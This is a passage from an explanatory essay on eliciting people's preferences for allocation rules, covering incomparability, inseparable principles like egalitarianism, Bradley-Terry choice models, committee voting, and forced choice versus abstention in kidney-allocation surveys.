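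But nothing forced her to accept either change, so an exploiter could not rely on this sequence. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first change, because it might lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything she prefers to A+. He then constructs a longer sequence in which the same caution costs her money. Suppose the charity uses A, and she knows that she will get up to four offers. She prefers to save money, other things being equal, but a dollar or two doesn't help her rank A against B.

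| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A but pays $1 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps A but pays $2 | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets B for free | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Gets B but pays $1 | Keeps A for free |

She reasons backwards. At offer 4, she might choose either option, since she can't rank them. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her paying $1 for B, and it can't get her anything she prefers to free B, so she would accept. At offer 2, she would be choosing between A for $2 and free B, and she might choose either. So if she refuses offer 1, she might end up paying $2 for A, and she can't expect to get anything she prefers to A for $1. She therefore accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for a rule she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

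She could protect herself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she refuses to pay $1 for A, she will also refuse to pay $2. If she then turns down free B, she won't pay $1 for it, so she keeps A. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing. The policy never requires her to choose something she likes less.

Gustafsson discusses a similar proposal by Rabinowicz, in which a person sticks to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. By the time she reaches offer 4, she can no longer get B for free. She doesn't prefer A to B minus a dollar, so it is hard to see why choosing B minus a dollar would be irrational. If she refused it because of an offer she can't get back, she would be letting a sunk cost influence her.

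His reply is weaker here than in ordinary cases of sunk costs. People who finish a bad meal because they have paid for it act against their preferences. The board member's policy never makes her do that, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson is right that her preferences at offer 4 give her no reason to follow the policy, but she can see in advance that following it will save her money. The dispute therefore depends on his assumption that only the options still available matter to a rational choice. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, money-pump arguments always need substantive assumptions, and one that is crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false.

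The policy also doesn't implicitly give her a complete ranking. After exchanging A+ for B, she will refuse A, but she may still exchange B for A+. If Gustafsson's argument succeeds, it shows only that she ought to have a ranking of A and B. A designer who forces her to choose would still not know which ranking she ought to have.

### What could tell these explanations apart?

A tie and an unranked pair look the same until one of the options changes. In the kidney pair that split answers 53 to 47, for example, one patient had 20 years to gain, but participants never saw an improved version of that patient with 22. Adding the improved patient would make three pairs, and a researcher could ask about each pair repeatedly.

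Suppose a participant chooses each of the two original patients half the time, and chooses the improved version of one over its original version 95 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she must also choose the improved patient over the other original patient 95 per cent of the time. If she still chooses each of those two about half the time, a single score with constant noise can't explain her answers.

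Such a result would not prove that the patients are incomparable. People may make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons, and it is easy to see that 22 years is better than 20 when everything else is the same. A researcher could test this explanation by including pairs that differ on several attributes but in which one patient is clearly better overall.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) offers a more precise prediction. In its model, a person with two utility functions combines them using a weight that varies a little each time she chooses. Her answers look noisy to an observer, in proportion to how much the two functions disagree about how far one option leads the other. If the board member's two weightings are the two functions, they disagree by 0.25 about A and B, by 0.015 about A+ and A, and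 not at all about A and C. Her answers should therefore waver most between A and B, and not at all between A and C.

They also model someone who can't tell options apart when their utilities are too close. Such a person should find it harder to choose between A+ and A than between A and B, because the totals of A+ and A are closer under both weightings. But the board member finds the choice between A+ and A easier.

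These tests can distinguish an unranked pair from a tie or near tie. To find out why the pair is unranked, a researcher has to ask questions other than which option the person would choose.

| Explanation | After more information and time | Is a colleague who prefers the other rule mistaken? | If the board agrees on exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She decides, and others with the same principles agree | One of them is | The weights could be wrong |
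| Vagueness | She is still undecided | There is no definite answer | The question is closed |
| Incomparability or parity | She is still undecided | No | The question stays open |
| Several permissible weightings | She may decide, but others may decide differently | No | Other weights would also have been permissible |

The answers in the last two columns would only show how she understands her own indecision, and she could be wrong about that. The first column describes an experiment in which a researcher could give a random half of the undecided participants more facts and more time, then compare their answers with those of the other half. If most of those given more facts and time settled on the same option, that would be good evidence of ignorance. If they settled on different options, they might be using different permissible weightings, or they might just have made up their minds.

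If the person remained undecided, the researcher could not rule out ignorance, because the person might not know how much weight each principle has. But there would be little point in collecting more facts about the patients. No result would distinguish incomparability from parity, because Raz and Chang would expect the same answers even though they disagree about whether the two options can still be compared.

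## Why can a question about one case miss a principle about the whole rule?

A person may know exactly how to weigh her principles and still be unable to answer a question about one case, because some principles, such as egalitarianism, depend on what the rule does in other cases. In their July 2026 preprint, Flanigan and Si show that if she answers anyway, her answers sometimes do not reflect the principle she cares about most at all, even though a score model fits them perfectly.

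### The three principles as formulas

Write $F$ for a decision rule and $F(x)$ for its output in case $x$. Let $v_i(x, F(x))$ be the benefit to recipient $i$ from that output, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all cases, counting each case by how often it comes up. Flanigan and Si measure egalitarianism by

$$u_{\text{egal}}(F) = 2 \cdot \min_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x, F(x))\big].$$

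The formula works out every recipient's average benefit and keeps only the lowest. (The factor of 2 just makes the numbers in their example convenient.)

For proportionality, each group $G_\ell$ has a target share $\alpha_\ell$, and the rule loses value as the actual shares move away from the targets:

$$u_{\text{prop}}(F) = -\sum_{\ell} \Big(\Pr\big[F(x) \text{ goes to a member of } G_\ell\big] - \alpha_\ell\Big)^2.$$

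This is the negative of the squared distance used in the earlier charity example, so higher is better and a perfect match gets 0.

Equal treatment needs a list $C$ of matched cases. Each entry has two cases, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in a protected characteristic, and a key $\eta$ that pairs each output in $x$ with its counterpart in $x'$. The measure is the share of matched cases that the rule decides alike:

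$$u_{\text{eq}}(F) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(x, x', \eta) \in C} \mathbf{1}\big\{F(x') = \eta(F(x))\big\}.$$

Other formulas would also be reasonable. A stricter person might say a rule satisfies equal treatment only if it decides every matched pair alike. Flanigan and Si note that people may not know which version they mean.

### Changing one output at a time

To find out what a principle implies for a single case, Flanigan and Si compare two rules that differ only in that case. They start with any rule $F$, change its output in case $x$ to $y$, and leave all its other outputs alone. They write the result as $F_{x \to y}$. Then they do the same with the other option, $y'$, and take the difference in value:

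$$\Delta^F(y, y'; x) = u(F_{x \to y}) - u(F_{x \to y'}).$$

A positive gap favours $y$ and a negative gap favours $y'$. The rule $F$ is the background because it determines the outcome in every other case.

A principle is perfectly separable if the gap is the same for every background. In the self-driving car dilemmas, "spare the larger group" is perfectly separable because sparing five people instead of two adds the same amount whatever the car does in other cases. A principle is inseparable if some backgrounds favour $y$ and others favour $y'$.

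Egalitarianism is inseparable in most allocation tasks. Flanigan and Si prove this for three or more recipients, where any two of them can compete for any good and people benefit only from what they receive. Suppose a good must go to either *a* or *b*. If *a* gets nothing in any other case while everyone else gets something, the lowest benefit is zero unless *a* gets this good, so egalitarianism favours *a*. If *b* is instead the one who otherwise gets nothing, it favours *b*. There are exceptions, such as when a charity chooses between two groups that both include the worst-off person. Her position then gives no reason to prefer either group.

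### How a principle disappears

The smallest example has two recipients, *a* and *b*, and two equally useful food parcels. The four possible rules are *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, where *ab* gives the first parcel to *a* and the second to *b*. Suppose *a* is a relative of the person answering the questions, who puts a weight of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on helping family. The family principle measures the share of parcels that go to *a*.

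| Rule | Egalitarianism (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *ba* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer asks her who should get the first parcel, but she doesn't know who will get the second. If *b* will get the second, giving the first to *a* turns *bb* into *ab*, a gain of 1 for egalitarianism. If *a* will get the second, giving *a* the first as well turns *ba* into *aa*, a loss of 1. The average of the two is zero. If she instead compares the strongest argument for each person, she also gets a tie, because each is a gain of 1.

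That leaves the family principle, which favours *a* by 0.5 in either background. After weighting, *a* has an advantage of 0.05 on the first parcel, and the same on the second. She therefore chooses *a* more often than *b* on both questions, the score model concludes that she wants *a* to have the parcels, and the learned rule gives *a* everything. Its value is 0.10, when 0.95 was attainable, so the regret is 0.85. Only the rule that gives *b* everything does worse, with a regret of 0.95. (If $e$ is the weight on family, the main text of the preprint prints this worst regret as $1 - e$, which would be 0.90 here. The derivation in the appendix gives $1 - e/2$, which agrees with the table.)

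Flanigan and Si use the weighted total only as a measure and don't claim that people must prefer the rule with the highest total. That caveat hardly matters in this example, because someone who is nine tenths egalitarian would object to a rule that leaves *b* with nothing.

The missing principle does affect how often she chooses *a*, but the effect is easy to mistake for noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that she chooses *a* is $1/(1 + e^{-0.05\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how steadily she answers. With $\beta = 10$, the value Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, she chooses *a* 62 per cent of the time. Someone who cared only about family would choose *a* 99 per cent of the time if they answered just as steadily, but 62 per cent of the time if they answered a tenth as steadily. A designer who doesn't know how noisy a person's answers are therefore can't tell an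 egalitarian who answers steadily from someone who cares only about family and answers erratically.

The effects of equal treatment can cancel out in the same way. Two pantries might be identical except for the religion of the people they serve, and each might compete with a third pantry in a separate case. Equal treatment then favours the first pantry over the third only if the rule picks the second over the third, which it does in half of the possible backgrounds.

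The cancellation also occurs with four, six or any other even number of equal parcels. In exactly half of the backgrounds, *a* gets fewer of the remaining parcels than *b*, and in the other half *a* gets more. Egalitarianism favours *a* in the first half and *b* in the second, always by the same amount.

### How a principle is misread

Proportionality also cancels if each recipient's target is one half, but not if *a*'s target is 0.6. With two recipients, the formula for the 0.6 target simplifies to $-2(p - 0.6)^2$, where $p$ is the share that goes to *a*. The rule *bb* has a value of −0.72, *aa* has −0.32, and the two even splits each have −0.02.

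The answer for the first parcel again depends on who gets the second. If *b* gets the second, giving the first to *a* raises the value from −0.72 to −0.02, a gap of +0.70. If *a* gets the second, giving *a* the first as well lowers the value from −0.02 to −0.32, a gap of −0.30. The average gap is +0.20, so she favours *a*. Comparing the strongest argument on each side also favours *a*, since 0.70 is more than 0.30. The same reasoning applies to the second parcel, so the learned rule gives both to *a*. This allocation has a value of −0.32, while either even split would have achieved −0.02.

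So a person who thinks *a* should get slightly more than half ends up with a rule that gives *a* everything. The rule acts on her mild lean towards *a* in every case, much as the kidney exchange turned a 60 to 40 split between two patients into a fixed priority. More parcels would not help, because although a rule for ten parcels could match the target by giving *a* exactly six, the average gap would still favour *a* by 0.04 on each parcel, so the learned rule would give *a* all ten. Even a target of 51 per cent would have this result.

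The distortion can also affect other principles. Suppose *b* is now the relative, and the person gives proportionality a weight of 0.8 and family a weight of 0.2. Proportionality favours *a* by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 and family favours *b* by 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so she chooses *a*. A designer who treats each answer as a judgment about that one parcel would conclude that she is slightly biased against her own relative.

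In principle, this error is easier to correct than the first one, because her answers contain information about proportionality. A designer who knew that she held the principle could interpret her answers correctly, which is one reason Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their principles directly.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Flanigan and Si call a principle perfectly inseparable if, on every question, half of the backgrounds favour one option by some fixed amount and the other half favour the other option by the same amount. Egalitarianism in the two-parcel example fits this definition. Suppose one person holds one or more such principles among others, and a second, imaginary person holds only the others, with their weights scaled up to add to one. They prove that both people answer every local pairwise comparison with the same probabilities, apart from a difference in the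 noise level.

The weight of a perfectly inseparable principle could therefore be anything from zero to just under one. This holds even with unlimited answers to every possible question, so neither a larger survey nor a better statistical method would help as long as the data consist only of local comparisons. If all the person's other principles are perfectly separable, a score model fits her answers exactly, so the designer has no misfit to investigate.

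For a perfectly inseparable principle, the list of gaps in favour of $y$ contains the same numbers as the list in favour of $y'$, in a different order. Any method of combining the numbers that ignores their order therefore gives the same result for both lists, so the principle adds the same amount to each side and the two amounts cancel.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The person always reaches a decision. She first combines the backgrounds within each principle and then combines the principles, by a weighted sum or something that behaves like one. The designer doesn't know her noise level. (If the designer did know it, along with the formula for every principle, the example above shows how an unexpectedly even split could reveal that some weight was missing.)

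The assumption most open to doubt is that she ignores the order of the list and so treats all backgrounds alike. She must give a background in which one pantry gets nothing for a year as much weight as one in which the charity shares the food out sensibly. Nobody literally weighs every background, because a rule for just the 28 pairs in the study by Freedman and colleagues could combine its answers in 2<sup>28</sup> ways, or about 268 million. But a person might come close without any calculation if she decides that the other parcels shouldn't affect her answer because she doesn't know who gets them.

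She might instead picture what probably happens in the other cases. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to *b* getting the other parcel. Egalitarianism then favours *a* by $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, and with her original weights the total advantage for *a* is

$$0.9\,(2q - 1) + 0.05.$$

At $q = 0.5$, only the 0.05 from the family principle is left, as before. But if she suspects that the charity already favours *a* and puts $q$ at 0.3, the total is −0.31, so she chooses *b* for the first parcel and, by the same reasoning, for the second. Her egalitarianism now affects her answers, but the learned rule gives both parcels to *b* and has a value of 0, the worst possible. To interpret her answers correctly, the designer would need to know what she had assumed about the rest of the rule.

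The theorem therefore applies only to respondents who have no expectations about other cases, and those who do have such expectations can mislead a designer even more.

Research on political surveys suggests that people do have such expectations. Two survey experiments in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) found that question order changed people's answers. Preferences on one issue that depended on the outcome of another explained these changes, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not. A person who treated all backgrounds alike would answer the same way in any order, so at least some respondents must have used the earlier questions to fill in the background. Answers may also drift as a person's view of the status quo changes, according to *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*. Its telephone survey of a random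 sample in Franklin County, Ohio, found that much of the public had preferences that depended on the outcomes of other issues, and that this was true for a wide range of issues.

It is less clear whether the same happens with imaginary patients or pantries. People know something about the existing budget when they answer a question about public spending, but a question about two invented patients gives them no background, so they might make one up or answer without one. The repeated kidney surveys recorded only choices, which don't show what participants assumed about everyone else on the waiting list.

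### Histories that change between questions

Even a simple principle can produce a cycle if the imagined background changes from one question to the next. Suppose that today's parcel could go to *a*, *b* or *c*, and a designer asks an egalitarian about each pair in turn. The egalitarian treats each question as a new day and each answer as a delivery. When she compares *a* with *b*, neither has received anything, so she picks *a* because it comes first on the page. She picks *b* over *c* for the same reason. By the time she compares *c* with *a*, she thinks of *a* as having had a parcel and *c* as having had none, so she picks *c*. She has chosen *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, and each choice was sensible given the history she had in mind.

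She could not have produced this cycle by averaging over one fixed set of histories. Let $p_F$ be the weight she gives to background $F$. The average gap between *a* and *b* is

$$\sum_F p_F \big[u(F_{x \to a}) - u(F_{x \to b})\big] = \bar{u}(a) - \bar{u}(b),$$

where $\bar{u}(a)$ is the average value of giving today's parcel to *a*. As long as the backgrounds and weights stay the same, *a* has the same average in the comparison with *c* as in the comparison with *b*. Each recipient therefore has a single number, and numbers can't form a cycle.

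This depends on averaging. A person who goes by the strongest argument on each side can have a cycle even with fixed backgrounds, as in this invented example, which shows the value of giving the parcel to each recipient:

| Background | Parcel to *a* | Parcel to *b* | Parcel to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

She chooses *a* over *b* because *a*'s largest advantage is 1, in the first background, while *b*'s is only 0.5. By the same reasoning, she chooses *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Each recipient's average is 0.5, so someone who compared averages would have no preference. Someone who counted the backgrounds in which each recipient does better would have the opposite cycle, because *b* does better than *a* in two of the three.

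Flanigan and Si mention in a footnote that inseparable principles can produce cycles. They suggest that this mismatch between principles and questions may explain some of the inconsistency researchers find in pairwise choices. Slips and ignoring small differences are separate explanations. A researcher could test for the mismatch by stating the same history in all three questions, which should remove a cycle caused by changing histories.

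However, stating the history may not be enough when the three pairs are separate cases, because a cycle can then be what the person wants. Imagine that one parcel can go only to *a* or *b*, a second only to *b* or *c*, and a third only to *c* or *a*. There are eight possible rules, and six of them leave someone with nothing. The other two give each recipient one parcel by choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, or the reverse. An egalitarian who has settled on one of these two rules will give the same cyclic answers every time.

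Her rule has an egalitarian value of 2/3 by the formula above. A model that gives each recipient one score can't reproduce her rule. Unless there are ties, the recipient with the highest score gets two parcels, the next gets one and the last gets none, so the value is 0. Asking her the same questions twenty more times would only confirm the cycle, and a researcher might conclude that she was irrational.

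### Committees and referendums

Election researchers have long known about a similar problem. In a committee election, a voter's preferences are separable if her opinion of each candidate doesn't depend on who else gets in. A voter who wants both halves of a city represented on a committee of two doesn't have separable preferences, because she can't say whether she wants a candidate from the north until she knows where the other member comes from. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) points out that voting on each candidate separately works well only if preferences are separable. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), research on elections with several winners usually assumes that they are.

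The dependence can run in only one direction. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) gives the example of a shopper who wants burgers with or without buns, but wants buns only if she can get burgers. She can answer a question about burgers on its own, but not one about buns.

Lang, in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, describes five voters who must decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Four want exactly one of the two and think building both would be the worst outcome. Of these four, two prefer the pool and two prefer the court. The fifth voter wants both. Lang says that the first four will feel "ill at ease" when asked about the pool alone, since their answer depends on whether the court is built.

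He also reports that, in experimental studies, most voters in such situations seem to answer optimistically, assuming that the other issue will turn out as they hope. The two who prefer the pool then vote for the pool and against the court, and the two who prefer the court do the opposite. With the fifth voter's support, both proposals pass by three votes to two, and four of the five voters get the outcome they wanted least. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a related paradox, in which voting issue by issue can select a combination that nobody supported. For example, if three voters choose candidates 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 respectively, each candidate has a majority and all three are elected, although no voter chose all three.

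Optimism is further evidence that people don't treat all backgrounds alike. It is less harmful when a designer is learning a rule for a single person, because nobody else's votes can spoil the combination that person has in mind. If the person has one favourite rule and answers every question according to it, her answers reproduce the rule, provided the model is flexible enough. But she must work out the whole rule beforehand, and she could still go wrong if two rules were equally good. In the two-parcel example, she might think of *ab* when answering the first question and *ba* when answering the second. Both are ideal, but together her answers give both parcels to *a*.

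Sources disagree somewhat about how common the problem is among voters. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites evidence that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare payments to families with children. Lang considers separability a very demanding assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice. Both can be right, because in an election on many issues the assumption requires every voter to have separable preferences on all of them, so a few exceptions break it. We can't infer much about allocation rules from either claim. Egalitarianism, proportionality and equal treatment depend on comparing what happens in different cases, so the frequency of the problem depends mainly on how many people hold these principles and how much weight they give them.

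The remedies from voting research carry over only partly. One remedy is a ballot that lets voters make their approval of a candidate depend on who else is elected. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) shows that computing the winner from such ballots can be prohibitively hard, even in restricted cases. *Ranking Sets of Objects* adds that more expressive ways of stating preferences require people to learn a complicated notation, which is often too much to ask. Lang and Xia's handbook chapter *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (2016) surveys the wider field.

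Lang favours voting on issues one at a time and announcing each result before the next vote. This would work well for the two parcels. If the designer told the respondent that *a* was getting the first parcel, she would give the second to *b*, and the learned rule would have the best possible value of 0.95. The example breaks Lang's condition for safe sequential voting, which is that nobody's preference on an issue may depend on issues still to be decided, but this causes no harm here because she can make up for either first choice with the second. With more recipients and unequal goods, an early answer could rule out the best allocation before she had seen the later cases. A decision rule must also deal with cases that nobody listed when the designer asked the questions, whereas a committee has only a few seats to fill.

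## What is lost when people are forced to choose?

If all of a person's principles are separable, she can answer a question about one case without knowing what happens in the others. She may still be unable to decide, and a forced choice then records a preference she doesn't have. How much harm this does depends on how she picks an answer when forced to.

To study this problem, Flanigan and Si use a model that represents the reasons for each side separately. A score model keeps only the difference between the two sides, so a difference near zero could mean that little is at stake or that a lot is at stake on both sides. In their examples, a person is indifferent about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits her mother or 1,000 strangers.

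### Adding up each side separately

Suppose principle $j$ has weight $w_j$ and favours option X over option Y by $d_j$, which is negative if it favours Y. The weighted reasons for each option are

$$s_X = \sum_{j:\, d_j > 0} w_j d_j, \qquad s_Y = \sum_{j:\, d_j < 0} w_j |d_j|.$$

The person is indifferent if the total, $s_X + s_Y$, is below an indifference threshold. If the total reaches that threshold, she is in conflict when the difference between the two sides, as a fraction of the total, is below a conflict threshold. Otherwise she clearly prefers the side with the stronger reasons.

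Flanigan and Si apply the same definitions to whole rules, so the definitions also apply to the food charity's board member. The table uses her first set of weights (0.40 for proportionality, 0.35 for egalitarianism and 0.25 for equal treatment), with both thresholds at 0.25.

| Comparison | Reasons for the first rule | Reasons for the second rule | Total | Difference as a share of the total | Result |
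|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.14 | Conflict |
| A against C | 0.40 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | A is better |
| B against C | 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.36 | B is better |

She is in conflict over A and B although her weights are exact. One way to understand this is that she doesn't trust her weights completely. With a conflict threshold of 0.25, a clear preference has to hold even when every principle that supports it loses 25 per cent of its weight and every principle that opposes it gains 25 per cent. A still beats C after these changes, by 0.30 to 0.25. B no longer beats A, because B's 0.35 falls to 0.26 while A's 0.27 rises to 0.33.

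The indifference threshold can produce odd results. Rule A+, from the small-improvement argument, differs from A only in giving the worst-off recipient a few more deliveries a year. The reasons for A+ add up to 0.035, which is below the threshold of 0.25, and there are none for A. The board member therefore counts as indifferent between the two, even though A+ is better in one respect and worse in none. Without the threshold, she clearly prefers A+ to A and is in conflict both between A and B and between A+ and B, which is the pattern the small-improvement argument describes.

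People's answers are also noisy, so Flanigan and Si make the model probabilistic. At the noise level in their simulations, the board member would report a conflict between A and B 58 per cent of the time, choose B 33 per cent and choose A 9 per cent. If she had to choose and answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, she would pick B 70 per cent of the time, and the designer would record a moderate preference for B.

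Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties long ago. In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), the probability of choosing option *i* over option *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta\, p_j}, \qquad \theta \ge 1,$$

and whatever probability is left over goes to a tie. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, all three answers have a probability of one third. (Researchers have since used models of this kind to train language models.) The formula for conflict in Flanigan and Si has the same form, except that θ increases with the total weight of the reasons. In Rao and Kupper's model, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the two scores. In the newer model, the board member reports a conflict 58 per cent of the time when a gap of 0.08 comes from reasons totalling 0.62, but only 26 per cent of the time when the same gap comes from reasons totalling 0.25.

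### Cycles that come from having to answer

Clear preferences cannot form a cycle in this model if the principles are separable. The option a person clearly prefers always has the higher weighted total, and with separable principles each option in a case keeps the same total in every comparison. Clear preferences therefore follow the ranking of these totals, which cannot contain a cycle. Flanigan and Si do not state this result or the others under this heading, but they follow from the paper's definitions.

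Without an indifference threshold, clear preferences are also transitive. If X beats Y and Y beats Z after every change of up to 25 per cent in each weight, then X also beats Z after every such change.

An indifference threshold can break transitivity. Suppose that, after weighting, X is ahead of Y by 0.2 on one principle and behind by 0.1 on another, while Y is behind Z by 0.1 on the first principle and ahead by 0.2 on the second. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person clearly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. X is ahead of Z by 0.1 on both principles, but these differences add up to only 0.2, so she counts as indifferent between them. If she has to choose between X and Z and tosses a coin, her three answers form a cycle half the time.

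Conflicts can produce cycles without any indifference threshold. If a respondent is in conflict over every pair among three options and tosses a coin for each pair, her answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate is the same for A, B and A+. She always chooses A+ over A, so a cycle occurs only if her two coin tosses favour A over B and B over A+.

A person who settles conflicts more systematically can produce a cycle that returns every time. Suppose her weights are 0.40 for proportionality and 0.30 for each of the other two principles, and three new rules have the following values after weighting:

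| Rule | Proportionality | Egalitarianism | Equal treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

She clearly prefers X to Y, with reasons of 0.20 against 0.10. The other two pairs are conflicts, with 0.25 on one side and 0.30 on the other. If she falls back on proportionality, her most important principle, in both conflicts, she picks Y over Z and Z over X. Together with her preference for X over Y, these choices form a cycle, so her answers would fail a strict test of transitivity however often a researcher repeated the questions. If she could say she was undecided about the two conflicting pairs, the cycle would disappear.

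### What the wrong weights cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much forced answers distort a learned rule. Each simulated case had five candidates with five features, and each principle valued one feature. This made every principle separable, which rules out errors from asking about one case at a time. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random. A learning program then chose informative questions, assumed the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, and continued until its estimates settled.

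Three groups of simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model, which is built into the program, unless they were in conflict or indifferent, with the thresholds for both set at 0.25. In those cases, the first group tossed a coin, the second followed the most important of their principles that favoured one candidate over the other, and the third chose the candidate most like themselves. A fourth group followed the model throughout, as a benchmark, and the program recovered their weights almost perfectly.

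For the other three groups, the error in the weights was between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The table shows how these errors affected the decisions. Average regret is the typical loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss the learned rule could cause in a single case, as a share of the largest gap possible.

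| What undecided people did | Average regret | Worst-case regret | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% | Neither of the two below |
| Followed their most important principle | 1.1% | 17% | Too much weight on that principle in 38 of 40 runs |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% | Towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs |

A fair coin distorts the weights because people can be conflicted even when the two sides aren't exactly equal. Between A and B, the program would predict that the board member chooses B 70 per cent of the time. If she chose it only half the time, the program would adjust her weights to explain the difference.

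The average losses are small because the learned rule only needs to rank the candidates roughly correctly, and the best of five random candidates is often well ahead. But the same weights can go badly wrong in a single case. In a smaller example, suppose a person gives two features weights of 0.60 and 0.40, but the program learns 0.73 and 0.27. One candidate has the highest possible value on the second feature and the lowest on the first. Another has the lowest value on the second feature and 0.37 on the first. The learned weights rate them equally, so a slightly higher value on the first feature would give the second candidate the kidney. By the true weights, the candidates are worth 0.40 and 0.22, so choosing the second loses 0.18.

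Low average regret may understate the harm of forced choice, because the average is over random candidates and the difficult combinations may be common in an actual waiting list. The loss also falls on particular people. If respondents who can't decide favour patients like themselves, the patients least like the respondents lose out.

The simulated weights were also unusually lopsided, because Flanigan and Si drew them from a distribution that tends to put most of the weight on one or two features. Someone whose weights were as even as the board member's would probably be in conflict more often, so forced answers might distort her weights more.

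### What people do when they can abstain

The simulations don't show what real people do when they are undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also abstain by choosing to "flip a coin".

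| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Designers can drop the coin flips or count each one as half a vote for each patient, but neither method reproduces the forced answers. The more popular patient's share is 83 per cent when people are forced to choose, 89 per cent when coin flips are dropped and 77 per cent when they are split. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences from the forced answers statistically significant, although each person gave 15 answers and a simple chi-squared test treats all the answers as independent.

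We can also use the totals to estimate roughly how the undecided answers would have gone under forced choice. For the more popular patient to go from 581 votes to 83 per cent of the total, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have to become votes for that patient. So undecided people don't seem to choose entirely at random when they have to answer. But we can't tell from this which of the simulated groups they resemble, because people who fell back on one important attribute would lean in the same direction as people with a weak overall preference.

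McElfresh and colleagues asked people about two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Real people therefore make choices like the odd verdict about A+ and A. They may notice a small difference and still think it shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, but a designer who uses forced choices would conclude that one drink a week matters.

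In a second study, 132 people each answered 40 questions with the coin flip available, and 26 of them never used it. For the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Five of the models represented different reasons for abstaining.

| When the person abstains | People for whom the model was best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
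| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute by a large enough margin | 0 |

A neural network was best for 30 people, an ordinary logit model for five, and random answering for one. The model for close scores is mathematically the same as another extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties, which Davidson published in 1970.

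The model in the last row is meant to represent conflict, and it was not the best model for anyone. This is weak evidence against conflict in the sense used here, because in that model one small opposing reason can block a decision. The model resembles Flanigan and Si's with the conflict threshold at its maximum of 1. Flanigan and Si describe their idea of conflict as a cross between the model for close scores and the model for two high scores. Those two were the best of the five for the most people, which is encouraging, but Flanigan and Si didn't fit their own model to these answers.

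The differences between the models are also small. Guessing among three possible answers gives each a probability of 33 per cent. The model for two high scores typically assigned a probability of about 44 per cent to the answers it had not seen, and the model in the last row assigned them 39 per cent. With only 20 answers to learn from, a model could easily come out best for a particular person by chance.

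McElfresh and colleagues also fitted these models to people who had to choose, and the two models based on the difference between scores did better than the ordinary logit. They take this as a sign that the models describe forced choices more accurately too. A simpler explanation may be that both models effectively double the gap between the patients' scores. Because the researchers limited every attribute's weight to between −1 and 1, this doubling let the models describe more consistent respondents than the ordinary logit could. The models for two high or two low scores don't double the gap, and they did no better than the ordinary logit.

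Research on consumers gives another reason to think that conflict makes people avoid decisions. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reported several studies in which people became more likely to postpone a decision, look for other options or accept the default when researchers added or improved options. A person who gave every option, including waiting, a fixed value and picked the highest would never do this, because another good option could not make her more likely to wait. But a new option that is better in some ways and worse in others can put people in conflict.

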